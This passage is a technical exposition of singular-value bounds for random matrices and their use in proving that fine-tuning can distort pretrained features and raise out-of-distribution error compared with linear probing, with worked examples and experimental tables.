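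However, c_δ can be tiny. Suppose the rows are standard normal, with k = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. The distance from one row to the span of the others is then the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is below h with probability at most 0.8h. Setting 0.8h = δ/k gives h ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, and dividing by √k gives c_δ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷. More data wouldn't increase c_δ, because the proof uses only k rows.

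Kumar and colleagues rely on this lemma when they make no Gaussian assumption. With 5,000 such inputs, the proof does not rule out a value of σ_max(Z)²/σ_min(Z)² above 10¹⁶. That is enough for their limit theorem, in which the feature error ε tends to zero, but not for any particular ε.

### Gaussian inputs

If the entries of an n-by-m matrix Z are independent standard normal numbers, then for every t > 0

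P( σ_min(Z) ≤ √n − √m − t ) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix*, trace this bound to two older results. Gordon's inequality shows that the average of σ_min(Z) is at least √n − √m. A concentration inequality then bounds the probability that σ_min(Z) falls far below its average. It applies because small changes to the entries of Z change σ_min(Z) only slightly. For any unit vector v, adding a matrix E to Z changes the length of Zv by at most ‖Ev‖, which is no more than the square root of the sum of E's squared entries.

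To get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, set t = √(2 log(1/δ)). For n = 5,000, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01,

σ_min(Z) ≥ 70.7 − 31.6 − 3.0 ≈ 36.

That is about 90 million times the 4 × 10⁻⁷ that Lemma 3 gives for the same matrix. Most of the difference comes from the rows that the density proof discards. If we keep all 5,000 rows, each column is about √4,001 ≈ 63 away from the span of the others, and the column-distance bound gives a lower bound of about 2 on σ_min. The remaining factor of 18 comes from the √m in the column-distance bound.

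The guaranteed lower bound of 36 is also close to the actual value of σ_min(Z). When n and m grow together with m/n → λ < 1, σ_min(Z)/√n tends to 1 − √λ and σ_max(Z)/√n tends to 1 + √λ. For λ = 0.2 and n = 5,000, these limits give σ_min(Z) ≈ 39 and σ_max(Z) ≈ 102.

Kumar and colleagues assume n ≥ 5m and n ≥ 10 log(1/δ). Each of the two subtracted terms is then at most √n/√5, so σ_min(Z) ≥ (1 − 2/√5)√n, which is about 0.1√n. The advice that the spread within S is moderate once n ≥ 5m comes from this calculation.

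The bound is uninformative when the matrix is nearly square. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, it is positive only when n ≥ 1,202. A sample of 1,100 inputs determines all 1,000 weights, but the bound gives no guarantee about how well.

### Sub-Gaussian inputs

Real features are not Gaussian. A weaker assumption is that the entries are sub-Gaussian, meaning that P(|ξ| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/B²) for some B. Every bounded variable qualifies, including discrete ones like pixel values, which have no density. For independent entries from one such distribution, with mean zero and variance 1, Rudelson and Vershynin prove that

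P( σ_min(Z) ≤ η(√n − √(m − 1)) ) ≤ (Cη)^(n−m+1) + exp(−cn)

for every η > 0. The constants C and c depend only on B. This covers every shape from tall to square. For a square matrix, √m − √(m − 1) is about 1/(2√m), so σ_min is typically of order 1/√m instead of √m. The term exp(−cn) has to be there for discrete entries. If every entry is ±1, two columns coincide with a small positive probability, and then σ_min = 0.

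The traditional proof for tall matrices uses a net, a finite set of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within some distance η of one of them. For one fixed v, the entries of Zv are independent with variance 1. *Recent developments in non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2013) shows that each has at least a fixed chance of exceeding ½ in size, so the probability that nearly all n of them stay small falls exponentially in n. This gives ‖Zv‖ ≥ c√n for a single v. A net on the sphere in m dimensions needs at most 2m(1 + 2/η)^(m−1) vectors, and the total failure probability is at most this number times the failure probability for one vector. Any other unit vector u lies within η of some v in the net, so

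‖Zu‖ ≥ ‖Zv‖ − η σ_max(Z).

The argument therefore needs an upper bound on σ_max before it can give a lower bound on σ_min. It also needs n to be a large multiple of m, because otherwise the net has too many points for the exponentially small probabilities to offset. To extend the bound beyond tall matrices, Rudelson and Vershynin return to the distance from each column to the span of the others. This distance is hard to bound when the entries are discrete because it depends on the arithmetic structure of the subspace, so they have to prove that random subspaces have no such structure.

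Independent entries are a strange assumption for features, since the features of one image are usually related. For tall matrices, *Recent developments in non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* points out that the entries of Zv need only be independent and sub-Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1, for every unit vector v. So different images have to be independent, but the features of one image only need to be uncorrelated, have variance 1 and satisfy the tail condition.

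### Heavy tails and the small-ball method

A lower bound on σ_min doesn't require even sub-Gaussian tails. Adding a row x to X adds xxᵀ to XᵀX, which can't decrease ‖Xv‖ for any v. An extreme input can therefore make σ_max very large, but it can't lower σ_min. The smallest singular value is small when almost all inputs are close to zero along some direction.

Koltchinskii and Mendelson (2013), in *Bounding the smallest singular value of a random matrix without concentration*, turn this into a proof. They define

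Q(u) = the smallest value, over all unit vectors v, of P(|x·v| ≥ u).

If Q(u) is not too small, then in every direction a reasonable share of inputs has a component of at least u. The mean of (x·v)² over the sample is at least u² times the share of sampled inputs with |x·v| ≥ u, so it is enough to show that this share is close to its expected value in all directions at once. A share lies between 0 and 1 however extreme the inputs are, which is why the method copes with heavy tails. (The proof replaces the jump at u by a ramp between u and 2u, so that it can compare the shares with a simpler random average of the inputs themselves.)

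Suppose the inputs have mean square 1 in every direction. Then for any τ > 0 with √(m/n) ≤ τQ(2τ)/16,

σ_min(X)² ≥ n τ² Q(2τ)/2

with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−Q(2τ)²n/8). The order of magnitude is right, but the constants are poor. For Gaussian inputs and τ = ½, Q(1) is 0.32 and the condition demands n ≥ 10,200m. With m = 1,000, that is about ten million inputs before the theorem guarantees σ_min ≥ 0.2√n. At n = 5,000 it gives nothing, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 36.

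A sharper theorem in the same paper assumes that P(|x·v| > u) ≤ L/u^(2+η) for every unit v. If η > 2, a condition slightly stronger than having four finite moments, then σ_min(X) ≥ √n − c√m with high probability, for a constant c that depends on L and η. This is the Gaussian rate up to the constant. If 0 < η < 2, the bound subtracts a larger term from √n, but σ_min is still close to √n once n is a large enough multiple of m.

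Koltchinskii and Mendelson identify two ways σ_min can be near zero: the distribution is almost concentrated on a few points, or its covariance is nearly degenerate. A rare feature is a simple case of the first. Suppose a feature equals 100 on one input in 10,000 and zero otherwise, so its mean square is 1. In a sample of 5,000, there is a 61% chance that the feature is zero on every input, in which case σ_min = 0. *The smallest singular value of heavy-tailed not necessarily i.i.d. random matrices* (2018) makes the same point about matrices whose entries nearly always take one value, since two rows or columns are then likely to be equal.

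A distribution with a density satisfies a small-ball condition. The probability of a slab around any hyperplane through the origin tends to zero with the slab's width, and by compactness some width makes this probability small for all hyperplanes at once. So σ_min grows like √n for large enough n under roughly the assumption of Lemma 3, plus finite second moments, and the fixed constant c_δ comes from a weakness in the proof rather than in the assumption.

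Xie and colleagues also need a small-ball bound for a test input. If x has a bounded density, then for every δ there is a c > 0 such that for any error Δ in the weights, (Δ·x)² ≥ c‖Δ‖² with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is useful for proving that one method is worse than another, because a method with a large weight error will seldom predict accurately on a test input by chance.

Other work needs no moment conditions. *The smallest singular value of random rectangular matrices with no moment assumptions* (2014) treats tall matrices whose entries need only be independent and not too concentrated around any one value. It also allows an arbitrary fixed matrix to be added, which covers features with a non-zero mean. *Comparison theorems for the minimum eigenvalue of a random positive-semidefinite matrix* (2025) compares the smallest eigenvalue of matrices like XᵀX with that of a matching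 Gaussian matrix. *Comparison theorems for the extreme eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix* (2026) shows that the resulting bound for a sample covariance matrix is correct to first order when n is much larger than the dimension, but its bound for the largest eigenvalue is less satisfactory.

### Upper bounds on σ_max

The linear-probing bound has σ_max(Z)² in the numerator. Kumar and colleagues control it with a general theorem by Joel Tropp, which for an n-by-m Gaussian matrix with n ≥ m reads

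P( σ_max(Z) ≥ s ) ≤ (n + m) exp(−s²/(2n)).

With n = 5,000, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 this gives σ_max(Z) ≤ 365. For Gaussian entries there is a better bound. The average of σ_max(Z) is at most √n + √m, and σ_max is as stable a function of the entries as σ_min, so

P( σ_max(Z) ≥ √n + √m + t ) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

The sharper lemma gives σ_max(Z) ≤ 105. Combined with σ_min(Z) ≥ 36, this lowers the bound on σ_max²/σ_min² from 102 to 8.5. The factor log(n/δ) in Kumar and colleagues' Gaussian result therefore comes from the choice of lemma, and using the sharper one removes it. Tropp's theorem is useful because it also covers matrices whose entries have different variances or depend on each other in a known way.

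For sub-Gaussian entries, σ_max(Z) is still at most a constant times √n with high probability. The proof bounds u·Zv for every pair of vectors u and v taken from nets on the unit spheres in n and m dimensions. If the entries have tails so heavy that their fourth moment is infinite, σ_max(Z)/√n is almost surely unbounded as the matrix grows, although σ_min may still satisfy the usual lower bound.

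### The angle between a random subspace and the features

The same two kinds of bound show how large cos θ is when the training subspace S points in a random direction. Let S have dimension m and the feature space dimension k, with k < m, inside a d-dimensional input space. Only their relative position matters, so Kumar and colleagues fix S as the span of the first m coordinate axes and take the feature space to be the column space of a random d-by-k matrix M with standard normal entries.

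A unit vector in the feature space has the form Mλ. Since its length is 1, λ must have length at least 1/σ_max(M). Projecting Mλ onto S keeps its first m coordinates, which are M₁λ, where M₁ contains the first m rows of M. The smallest length that can remain is cos θ, so

cos θ ≥ σ_min(M₁)/σ_max(M).

M₁ is an m-by-k Gaussian matrix. Inserting the Gaussian bound for σ_min and Tropp's bound for σ_max gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to small changes in the constants inside the logarithms,

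cos θ ≥ (√m − √k − √(2 log(1/δ))) / √(d log(2d/δ)).

For m = 5,000, k = 100, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 57.7 and the denominator is 381, so the proved bound is about 0.15. The estimate of 0.6 for these sizes ignored the logarithm. As the dimensions grow in proportion, the exact limit of cos θ is

√( (m/d)(1 − k/d) ) − √( (k/d)(1 − m/d) ),

which is 0.63 here. The difference matters because the linear-probing bound contains 1/cos²θ, which is about 44 for the proved value and 2.5 for the limit. Nearly all of the loss comes from σ_max(M). Replacing Tropp's bound by √d + √k + t raises the guarantee to about 0.51.

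The directions perpendicular to S, which the training data miss, also form a random subspace, of dimension d − m. In this example d − m is also 5,000, so the features make a similar angle with this subspace. The lower bound on fine-tuning error uses this second angle.

Lemma 3 shows that cos θ > 0 with probability 1, because M₁ has a density. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that a zero cosine is very unlikely. But real subspaces aren't random, and cos θ was exactly zero in the example of truth probes trained without negated statements.

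### Weyl's inequality and the sine-theta theorem

Pretraining produces an estimate B₀ of the ideal map B⋆, so proofs also need to know how singular values and subspaces change when a matrix changes a little. For singular values, Weyl's inequality answers this:

|σ_i(A + E) − σ_i(A)| ≤ σ_max(E).

Adding a matrix E to a tall matrix A changes its smallest singular value by at most ‖E‖, because ‖(A + E)v‖ ≥ ‖Av‖ − ‖Ev‖. Kumar and colleagues apply this bound to the matrix whose smallest singular value is cos θ, and show that replacing the ideal features B⋆ with the pretrained features B₀ changes cos θ by at most ε. If the ideal features have cos θ = 0.15 with the training subspace and ε = 0.05, the pretrained features have cos θ of at least 0.10. If ε is 0.15 or more, the inequality no longer rules out a cosine of zero.

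Singular vectors are much less stable than singular values. The diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 0.99 has singular vectors along the coordinate axes. Changing its off-diagonal zeros to 0.01 moves the singular values by only 0.004 but turns the singular vectors by 22.5°, because the two singular values were so close together.

The sine-theta theorem, in Wedin's version, accounts for this with a gap. Let M = A + E, and compare the subspaces spanned by the top q left singular vectors of A and of M. If θ is now the largest principal angle between them, then

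sin θ ≤ σ_max(E) / (σ_q(A) − σ_{q+1}(M)),

provided the denominator is positive. By Weyl's inequality σ_{q+1}(M) is at most σ_{q+1}(A) + σ_max(E). Write r for the gap σ_q(A) − σ_{q+1}(A) divided by σ_max(E). For r > 1 the bound becomes

sin θ ≤ 1/(r − 1).

If the gap is ten times the noise, the angle is at most 6.4°. When A is a matrix of task weights that depend on k shared features, σ_{k+1}(A) = 0, so the gap is σ_k(A), which is small when task diversity is weak. The theorem holds in the same form for right singular vectors, which span the feature space in that case.

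Liu and colleagues need a finer result for their narrow two-layer network, which replaces a matrix M of noisy labels by its best approximation of rank q, written [M]_q. They care about one column, which belongs to the main task. Existing bounds on the error of the whole matrix, σ_max([M]_q − [A]_q), always exceed σ_max(E). With such a bound one could never show that sharing features beats training on the main task alone. Their bound for column j, where a_j and e_j are the columns of A and E, is

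(‖a_j‖ + ‖e_j‖)/(r − 1) + ‖Pe_j‖,

where P projects onto the top q left singular vectors of A. The proof writes [M]_q and [A]_q as projections of M and A, then uses the sine-theta theorem to compare the two projections.

Suppose q = 10 and the noise in the column is spread over 1,000 dimensions with variance 1 in each. Then ‖e_j‖ is about 32, but ‖Pe_j‖ is only about 3. If ‖a_j‖ = 100 and r = 21, the bound is about 10, so the low-rank step has removed at least two-thirds of the noise. For r to be 21, the gap must be at least 660, far more than the main task's own column could supply, so the signal has to come from the auxiliary tasks.

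### Averages of 1/σ_min²

A bound that holds with probability 99% doesn't bound the average error, because the error on the remaining 1% of training sets could be enormous. Bounding the expected error requires the average of 1/σ_min(X)², which equals the average of ‖X†‖². Here X† = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is the pseudoinverse that turns labels into least-squares weights, and ‖X†‖ is its largest singular value.

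Liu and colleagues start from a known tail bound for an n-by-m Gaussian matrix G. Up to a constant below 1, the probability that ‖G†‖ exceeds s is at most

( e√n / ((n − m + 1)s) )^(n−m+1).

The average of ‖G†‖^p is the integral of p s^(p−1) P(‖G†‖ > s) over all s > 0. They split the integral at a threshold, bound the probability by 1 below it and by the tail bound above it, and choose the threshold that makes the total smallest. For n > m + p − 1 this yields

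E‖G†‖^p ≤ ( e√n / (n − m − p + 1) )^p.

With n = 5,000, m = 1,000 and p = 2, the root mean square of 1/σ_min is at most 0.048, which corresponds to a constant σ_min of about 21. The limiting value of σ_min is 39, so the bound is within a factor of 2 of the limit. For p = 2 the condition is n > m + 1. This condition is necessary, since the average of 1/σ_min² is infinite for a square Gaussian matrix. The paper's theorem on narrow networks also involves the product ‖X†‖²‖X‖². Separating its factors with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality requires fourth moments, and hence n > m + 3.

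### Decaying spectra and dependent samples

All the numerical examples so far assume equal variance in every direction. Features of trained networks tend to have a few strong directions and many weak ones. If the inputs are Gaussian with second-moment matrix Σ, then X = GΣ^(1/2) and

σ_min(X) ≥ σ_min(G) √σ_min(Σ).

(This product rule requires tall or square matrices, as Kumar and colleagues are careful to check. The row (1, 0) and the column (0, 1)ᵀ both have singular value 1, but their product is 0.)

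If m = 1,000 and the j-th direction has mean square 1/j², the lower bound on σ_min for n = 5,000 falls from 36 to 0.036. No proof could raise it above about 0.07, because that is the length of the column of X for the weakest direction, and σ_min can't exceed it. The ratio σ_max²/σ_min² is then around a million or more, and so is the linear-probing bound. Leaving the weakest directions out of S would raise σ_min(Z), but the theorem requires S to contain every training input.

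Whether the actual error is that large depends on the test inputs. For Gaussian inputs the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is exactly Σ⁻¹/(n − m − 1), so the trace formula for the expected excess error of least squares becomes

σ² tr(Σ_ood Σ_id⁻¹) / (n − m − 1).

The in-distribution error is 0.25σ², whatever the spectrum. If the test inputs instead have mean square 1 in all 1,000 directions, the error is about 83,000σ². A proof that uses E‖X†‖² does not distinguish these cases, and it gives a bound of about 2.3 million σ² for the in-distribution error. The lemmas on σ_min bound the error in the worst test direction, which may hardly ever matter when the spectrum decays. The limiting spectra of random features allow more exact statements.

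Dependence between samples is harder to fix. Suppose a data set of 5,000 satellite images consists of 500 scenes with ten identical copies each. With m = 1,000, the matrix has rank at most 500, so σ_min = 0, but the Gaussian formula with n = 5,000 gives a lower bound of 36. With m = 100, XᵀX is ten times what it would be for the 500 distinct scenes alone, and the correct bound is √10 × (√500 − √100 − 3.0) ≈ 29 instead of 58. Near-copies such as overlapping tiles and neighbouring video frames have much the same effect. Every theorem above assumes independent rows.

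A developer with a particular training set knows both X and B₀, and so can compute σ_min(XB₀ᵀ) directly instead of relying on a probabilistic lower bound and its assumptions. The feature error ε still has to come from a theorem about pretraining.

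## Why fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning trains the feature map as well as the head, so it can correct errors left by pretraining, and it usually gives higher in-distribution accuracy than linear probing. But Kumar and colleagues proved that it can have a much larger OOD error than linear probing, even when it starts from perfect features. Training on the labelled data changes the features along some input directions but not others, and a single head must then fit both the changed and the unchanged features.

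### An example with one training input

Suppose the true weights are w⋆ = (0.8, 0.6), and pretraining has found a single feature, B₀, that equals w⋆. The only labelled input is (1, 0), with label 0.8. Linear probing fits the head v by solving 0.8v = 0.8, which gives v = 1 and correct predictions everywhere.

Now start the head at 0 and fine-tune. Write the feature as B = (b₁, b₂). Theorists usually study gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. For the squared error (vb₁ − 0.8)² it gives

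dv/dt = 2(0.8 − vb₁)b₁, db₁/dt = 2(0.8 − vb₁)v, db₂/dt = 0.

The second component stays at 0.6 because the training input is zero there. The other two equations imply that v·dv/dt = b₁·db₁/dt, so v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −0.64. Training stops when vb₁ = 0.8, which gives v ≈ 0.736 and b₁ ≈ 1.087. On the input (0, 1) the model predicts 0.736 × 0.6 ≈ 0.44 instead of 0.6.

A head of 0.736 was enough to fit the label because b₁ had grown. The second component had not, so it still needed a head of 1.

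Training the head faster reduces the damage. If its learning rate is ten times the feature's, the conserved quantity becomes v²/10 − b₁², and the prediction on (0, 1) rises to 0.56.

### A lower bound that holds throughout training

The general theorem keeps the linear setting of the probing bound, with noiseless labels, k features and labelled inputs that span an m-dimensional subspace S. Let S⊥ contain all directions perpendicular to S, and assume m < d − k, so that S⊥ has more than k dimensions. By Theorem 3.3 of the preprint (3.2 in the published version), fine-tuning satisfies, at every time during training,

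√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ_ood) · ( (cos θ⊥/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖)/(1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ).

- θ⊥ is the largest principal angle between the pretrained feature space and S⊥. Its cosine is zero if some combination of the features lies entirely inside S.
- φ measures how wrong the starting head v₀ is, through φ² = |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²|. A head that starts at zero has φ = ‖w⋆‖², and a random head usually has a φ of at least the same order. If v₀ = v⋆, then φ = 0 and the bound is empty.
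- ε is the feature error, as before. It enters with a minus sign because the errors from fine-tuning might happen to cancel those from pretraining. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely but could not rule it out, so the theorem is informative only for good features.
- σ_min(Σ_ood) is the mean square of the test inputs in the direction where they vary least.

In the example, with Σ_ood equal to the identity, the formula gives 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15, and the actual error is 0.158. The close match is partly luck, since the published proof drops constant factors near its end. If the true weights and the feature are both (0.96, 0.28), the formula gives 0.070, but the same calculation as above gives an actual error of 0.062. So the inequality is slightly too strong as printed, and one should read it as holding up to a constant. (Strictly, both examples need a third input coordinate to satisfy m <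 d − k. Adding one that neither the weights nor the feature depend on changes none of the numbers.)

### Why the head and the features can't both come out right

Write r = XBᵀv − y for the list of training errors. Gradient flow on the sum of squared errors is

dv/dt = −2BXᵀr, dB/dt = −2v rᵀX.

For any direction u in S⊥, Xu = 0, so Bu never changes. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the features of such an input exactly as pretraining made them. The two equations also give (dv/dt)vᵀ = B(dB/dt)ᵀ, and it follows that the matrix

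vvᵀ − BBᵀ

stays constant throughout training. Earlier work on deep linear networks had already proved this conservation law.

The argument is shortest when the features are perfect, the head starts at zero, ‖w⋆‖ = 1 and Σ_ood is the identity. The rows of B₀ are perpendicular unit vectors, so B₀B₀ᵀ = I and hence BBᵀ = I + vvᵀ at all times. The learned weights Bᵀv then have squared length

vᵀBBᵀv = ‖v‖² + ‖v‖⁴.

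If the head v equalled the correct head v⋆, which has length 1, the learned weights would have length √2 instead of 1. The weights have the correct length only if ‖v‖ = 0.786, which puts v at least 0.214 away from v⋆.

An error in the head causes wrong predictions in S⊥. For u in S⊥, the prediction is v·B₀u, which is off by (v − v⋆)·B₀u. By the definition of θ⊥, there is such a u of length at most 1 for which B₀u points along v − v⋆ and has length cos θ⊥. The error in the learned weights is therefore at least cos θ⊥ ‖v − v⋆‖. Even if ‖v‖ is chosen to minimise the larger of the two errors, √L_ood ≥ 0.13 cos θ⊥ at every time, for any number of features.

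For imperfect features and other starting heads, Kumar and colleagues multiply the conserved matrix by v⋆ on both sides:

(v₀·v⋆)² − ‖B₀ᵀv⋆‖² = (v·v⋆)² − ‖Bᵀv⋆‖².

Suppose the learned weights are within a small distance Δ of w⋆. Then v is within (Δ + ε‖w⋆‖)/cos θ⊥ of v⋆, by the argument about S⊥. So B₀ᵀv⋆ and Bᵀv⋆ are both close to w⋆, their squared lengths are nearly equal, and (v₀·v⋆)² must be close to (v⋆·v⋆)². This means φ must have been small from the start, so a large φ rules out a small Δ.

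The published proof repeats two slips from the preprint. Lemma A.7 states L_ood ≤ σ_min(Σ_ood)‖Δ‖², but both its derivation and the theorem need ≥. Equation A.49 uses v⋆ where it should use the fine-tuned head v. The proof has already shown that v is close to v⋆, so correcting this second slip changes only constants.

The factor √k also looks avoidable. It arises because the proof bounds σ_max(B) by the square root of the sum of B's squared entries. The conservation law directly gives σ_max(B)² ≤ 1 + ‖v‖², a bound that does not depend on k.

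A more serious limitation is that the theorem uses the largest principal angle, θ⊥. If even one combination of features lies inside S, then cos θ⊥ = 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing, however much fine-tuning distorts the other features. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest principal angle could replace the largest, but this can't hold without a further condition. Suppose the features are the first two input coordinates, the labels equal the first coordinate, and the training inputs vary only along that coordinate. The second feature lies in S⊥, so the smallest angle is zero. The conjectured lower bound on the error is therefore positive, even though fine-tuning from a zero head converges to exactly the right weights.

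### When linear probing provably has the lower error

Theorem 3.5 of the preprint combines this lower bound with the upper bound for linear probing. It assumes that the ideal features have a non-zero cosine with both S and S⊥. As B₀ approaches B⋆, the OOD error of probing falls at least as fast as a constant times ε², while that of fine-tuning stays above a positive constant. The ratio of probing error to fine-tuning error therefore tends to zero in probability. This holds even if fine-tuning stops when its OOD error is lowest.

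For Gaussian inputs there is also an explicit threshold. If n ≥ 5m and n ≥ 10 log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ probing beats fine-tuning at every time, provided that

ε < C · cos θ⊥ cos²θ · δ² / (√k log(n/δ)).

Here θ is the largest principal angle between the ideal features and S, θ⊥ is the largest principal angle between the ideal features and S⊥, and C is an unspecified constant. Suppose d = 10,000, k = 100, m = 5,000, n = 25,000 and δ = 0.1, and cos θ and cos θ⊥ are both 0.63, as for a random S of this size. The right-hand side is then 2 × 10⁻⁵ times C. For comparison, two completely unrelated feature maps have ε = 1.4, so the theorem applies only to nearly perfect features.

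Much of this strictness comes from the proof. The √k can be avoided, and the logarithm can be too if one uses the sharper Gaussian bound on σ_max. Kumar and colleagues' lemma on random heads shows that φ² is at least of order δ, so one factor of δ is enough. These changes raise the threshold to about 0.025, again times a constant.

In distribution, by contrast, fine-tuning does better than training only a head on frozen features. When w⋆ is not a combination of the learned features, the head generally can't match it in all m directions of S, because it has only k < m parameters. Fine-tuning can change the features until the fit is perfect. In these linear networks, every local minimum of the training loss is global, so fine-tuning has zero ID error if it converges to a local minimum.

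This assumes there are enough examples to span the ID inputs. With very few examples, even ID test inputs lie partly outside S. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which probing could outperform fine-tuning in distribution with very little data, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 data sets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

### Fine-tuning from a probed head

The damage depends on how wrong the starting head is, so a natural remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune. Practitioners had used this two-stage method before, though not to improve OOD accuracy. In the first example, probing gives v = 1 and zero training error. Both gradients are then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the predictions remain exact.

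Kumar and colleagues prove the same for any number of perfect features. This result is limited because probing alone already has no OOD error when the features are perfect. For imperfect features, they could not derive an upper bound on the error of the two-stage method, because the path the parameters take during fine-tuning generally has no closed form.

With one feature, however, the conservation law is enough to find the endpoint. Let the true weights be (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) and the learned feature be (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), which is off by 0.23. The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the third coordinate is always 0.

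| Method | Final head | Learned weights | Error in the first two weights | Error in the third weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.960 | (0.461, 0.614, 0.576) | 0.224 | 0.024 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 0.736 | (0.640, 0.480, 0.442) | 0 | 0.158 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 0.976 | (0.640, 0.480, 0.586) | 0 | 0.014 |

The probed head is already close to 1, so fine-tuning from it corrects the first two components of the feature while barely changing the head. If the test inputs vary equally in all three directions, fine-tuning from zero has a smaller total error than probing (0.158 compared with 0.225). This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the features are too poor for its lower bound to apply. The two-stage method has by far the smallest error, but this is only one example, and no theorem shows that the advantage holds in general.

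### The ten distribution shifts of 2022

Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on image classifiers that were standard at the time. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, for most data sets and a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet. They chose learning rates and stopping times using only ID accuracy. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent.

| Training data and test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
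|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes) | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet (sketches, tested on other styles) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images (North America, tested on Africa and Europe) | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
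| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

In distribution, the averages were 85.1% for fine-tuning, 82.9% for probing and 85.7% for the two in sequence.

Probing beats fine-tuning OOD by 6.9 points on average, but most of that advantage comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Over the other seven tests, the average advantage is only 1.2 points. On DomainNet, fine-tuning was also less accurate than probing in distribution (84.5% compared with 89.4%), possibly because the training set has only about 20,000 images. The theory predicts that fine-tuning will be more accurate in distribution, so feature distortion may not fully explain the DomainNet OOD gap, which is the largest in the table.

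On Entity-30, probing alone beat the two-stage method by 0.9 points, a difference within the experimental uncertainty, although Kumar and colleagues describe the two-stage method as the best on all ten tests. Probing also stayed slightly ahead on Living-17 when they replaced the pretrained network with a CLIP model. With the vision transformer, probing reached 87.6%, the two-stage method 86.1% and fine-tuning 81.5%.

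The theorem covers every moment of training, so early stopping should not prevent the damage from fine-tuning. To test this, Kumar and colleagues chose each method's settings using OOD data. Average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing. On the satellite images, however, fine-tuning did better, with 40.2% against 37.1% for probing.

### Where fine-tuning won

Fine-tuning beat probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which contain new images collected in much the same way as the originals. Damage to features outside the span of the training inputs matters little when the test inputs hardly leave that span.

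Fine-tuning also did better than probing when the pretrained features were worse. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues used features from an older contrastive method whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% lower. Fine-tuning then reached 96% in distribution and 71% OOD, compared with 92% and 66% for probing. Both exceptions fit the theory, which requires a small ε and test inputs with large components outside S. But developers can't measure ε, so it is hard to tell in advance which case applies.

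Other ways of protecting the features also helped, but less than the two-stage method. On Living-17, training the head with a learning rate ten times higher narrowed the OOD gap between fine-tuning and probing, and so did penalising changes to the pretrained feature weights. Freezing the features and training a second network alongside them gave 81.0% OOD accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the two-stage method.

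### How far the features moved

The theory also predicts that fine-tuning changes features more for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, and changes them much less if it starts from a probed head. Kumar and colleagues measured the average distance between each image's features before and after training. The distances here are multiplied by 100.

| Data | Fine-tuning, ID | Fine-tuning, OOD | Two-stage, ID | Two-stage, OOD |
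|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and STL | 2.23 | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Satellite images | 4.87 | 5.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of the ten comparisons, but the differences are modest. In the linear theory, the features of inputs in S⊥ do not move, whereas here the OOD features moved between 76% and 115% as far as the ID features. Real test images evidently have large components in the directions that training covers. The starting head had a much clearer effect, since probing first reduced the movement by a factor of at least 8 on every data set.

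### The size of the head in language models

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) uses the neural tangent kernel to extend the analysis to nonlinear networks. This kernel describes how a small gradient step on one example changes a network's output on another. Treating the kernel as constant means replacing the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights.

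Let V be the head, now a matrix with one row per class, and let g(x) be the features. Let K be the kernel of the feature map, and let δᵢ be the difference between the correct label of example i, written as a vector, and the predicted probabilities. One pass of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the features and the output by

η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ δᵢ and η Σᵢ [ (g(x)·g(xᵢ) + 1) I + V K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ ] δᵢ.

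For a linear feature map, K(x, xᵢ) is x·xᵢ times the identity. It is zero when x is perpendicular to every training input, which gives the first step of Kumar and colleagues' proof.

Doubling the head V doubles the change in the features but quadruples the resulting change in the output, because V appears once in the former and twice in the latter. With a larger head, the features therefore move less for the same effect on the output. Probing also makes the errors δᵢ smaller, because the predictions are already better when fine-tuning begins.

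Probing tends to make the head much larger, because classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a correct classifier scales up its scores. Tomihari and Sato measured this with the language model RoBERTa on two small text-classification data sets, CB and RTE. The norm of the head was below 1 before training and after ordinary fine-tuning, but about 25 and 31 after probing. Starting fine-tuning from the probed head reduced the change in the features from 22.1 to 12.0 on CB and from 21.6 to 4.7 on RTE. When they rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, as predicted.

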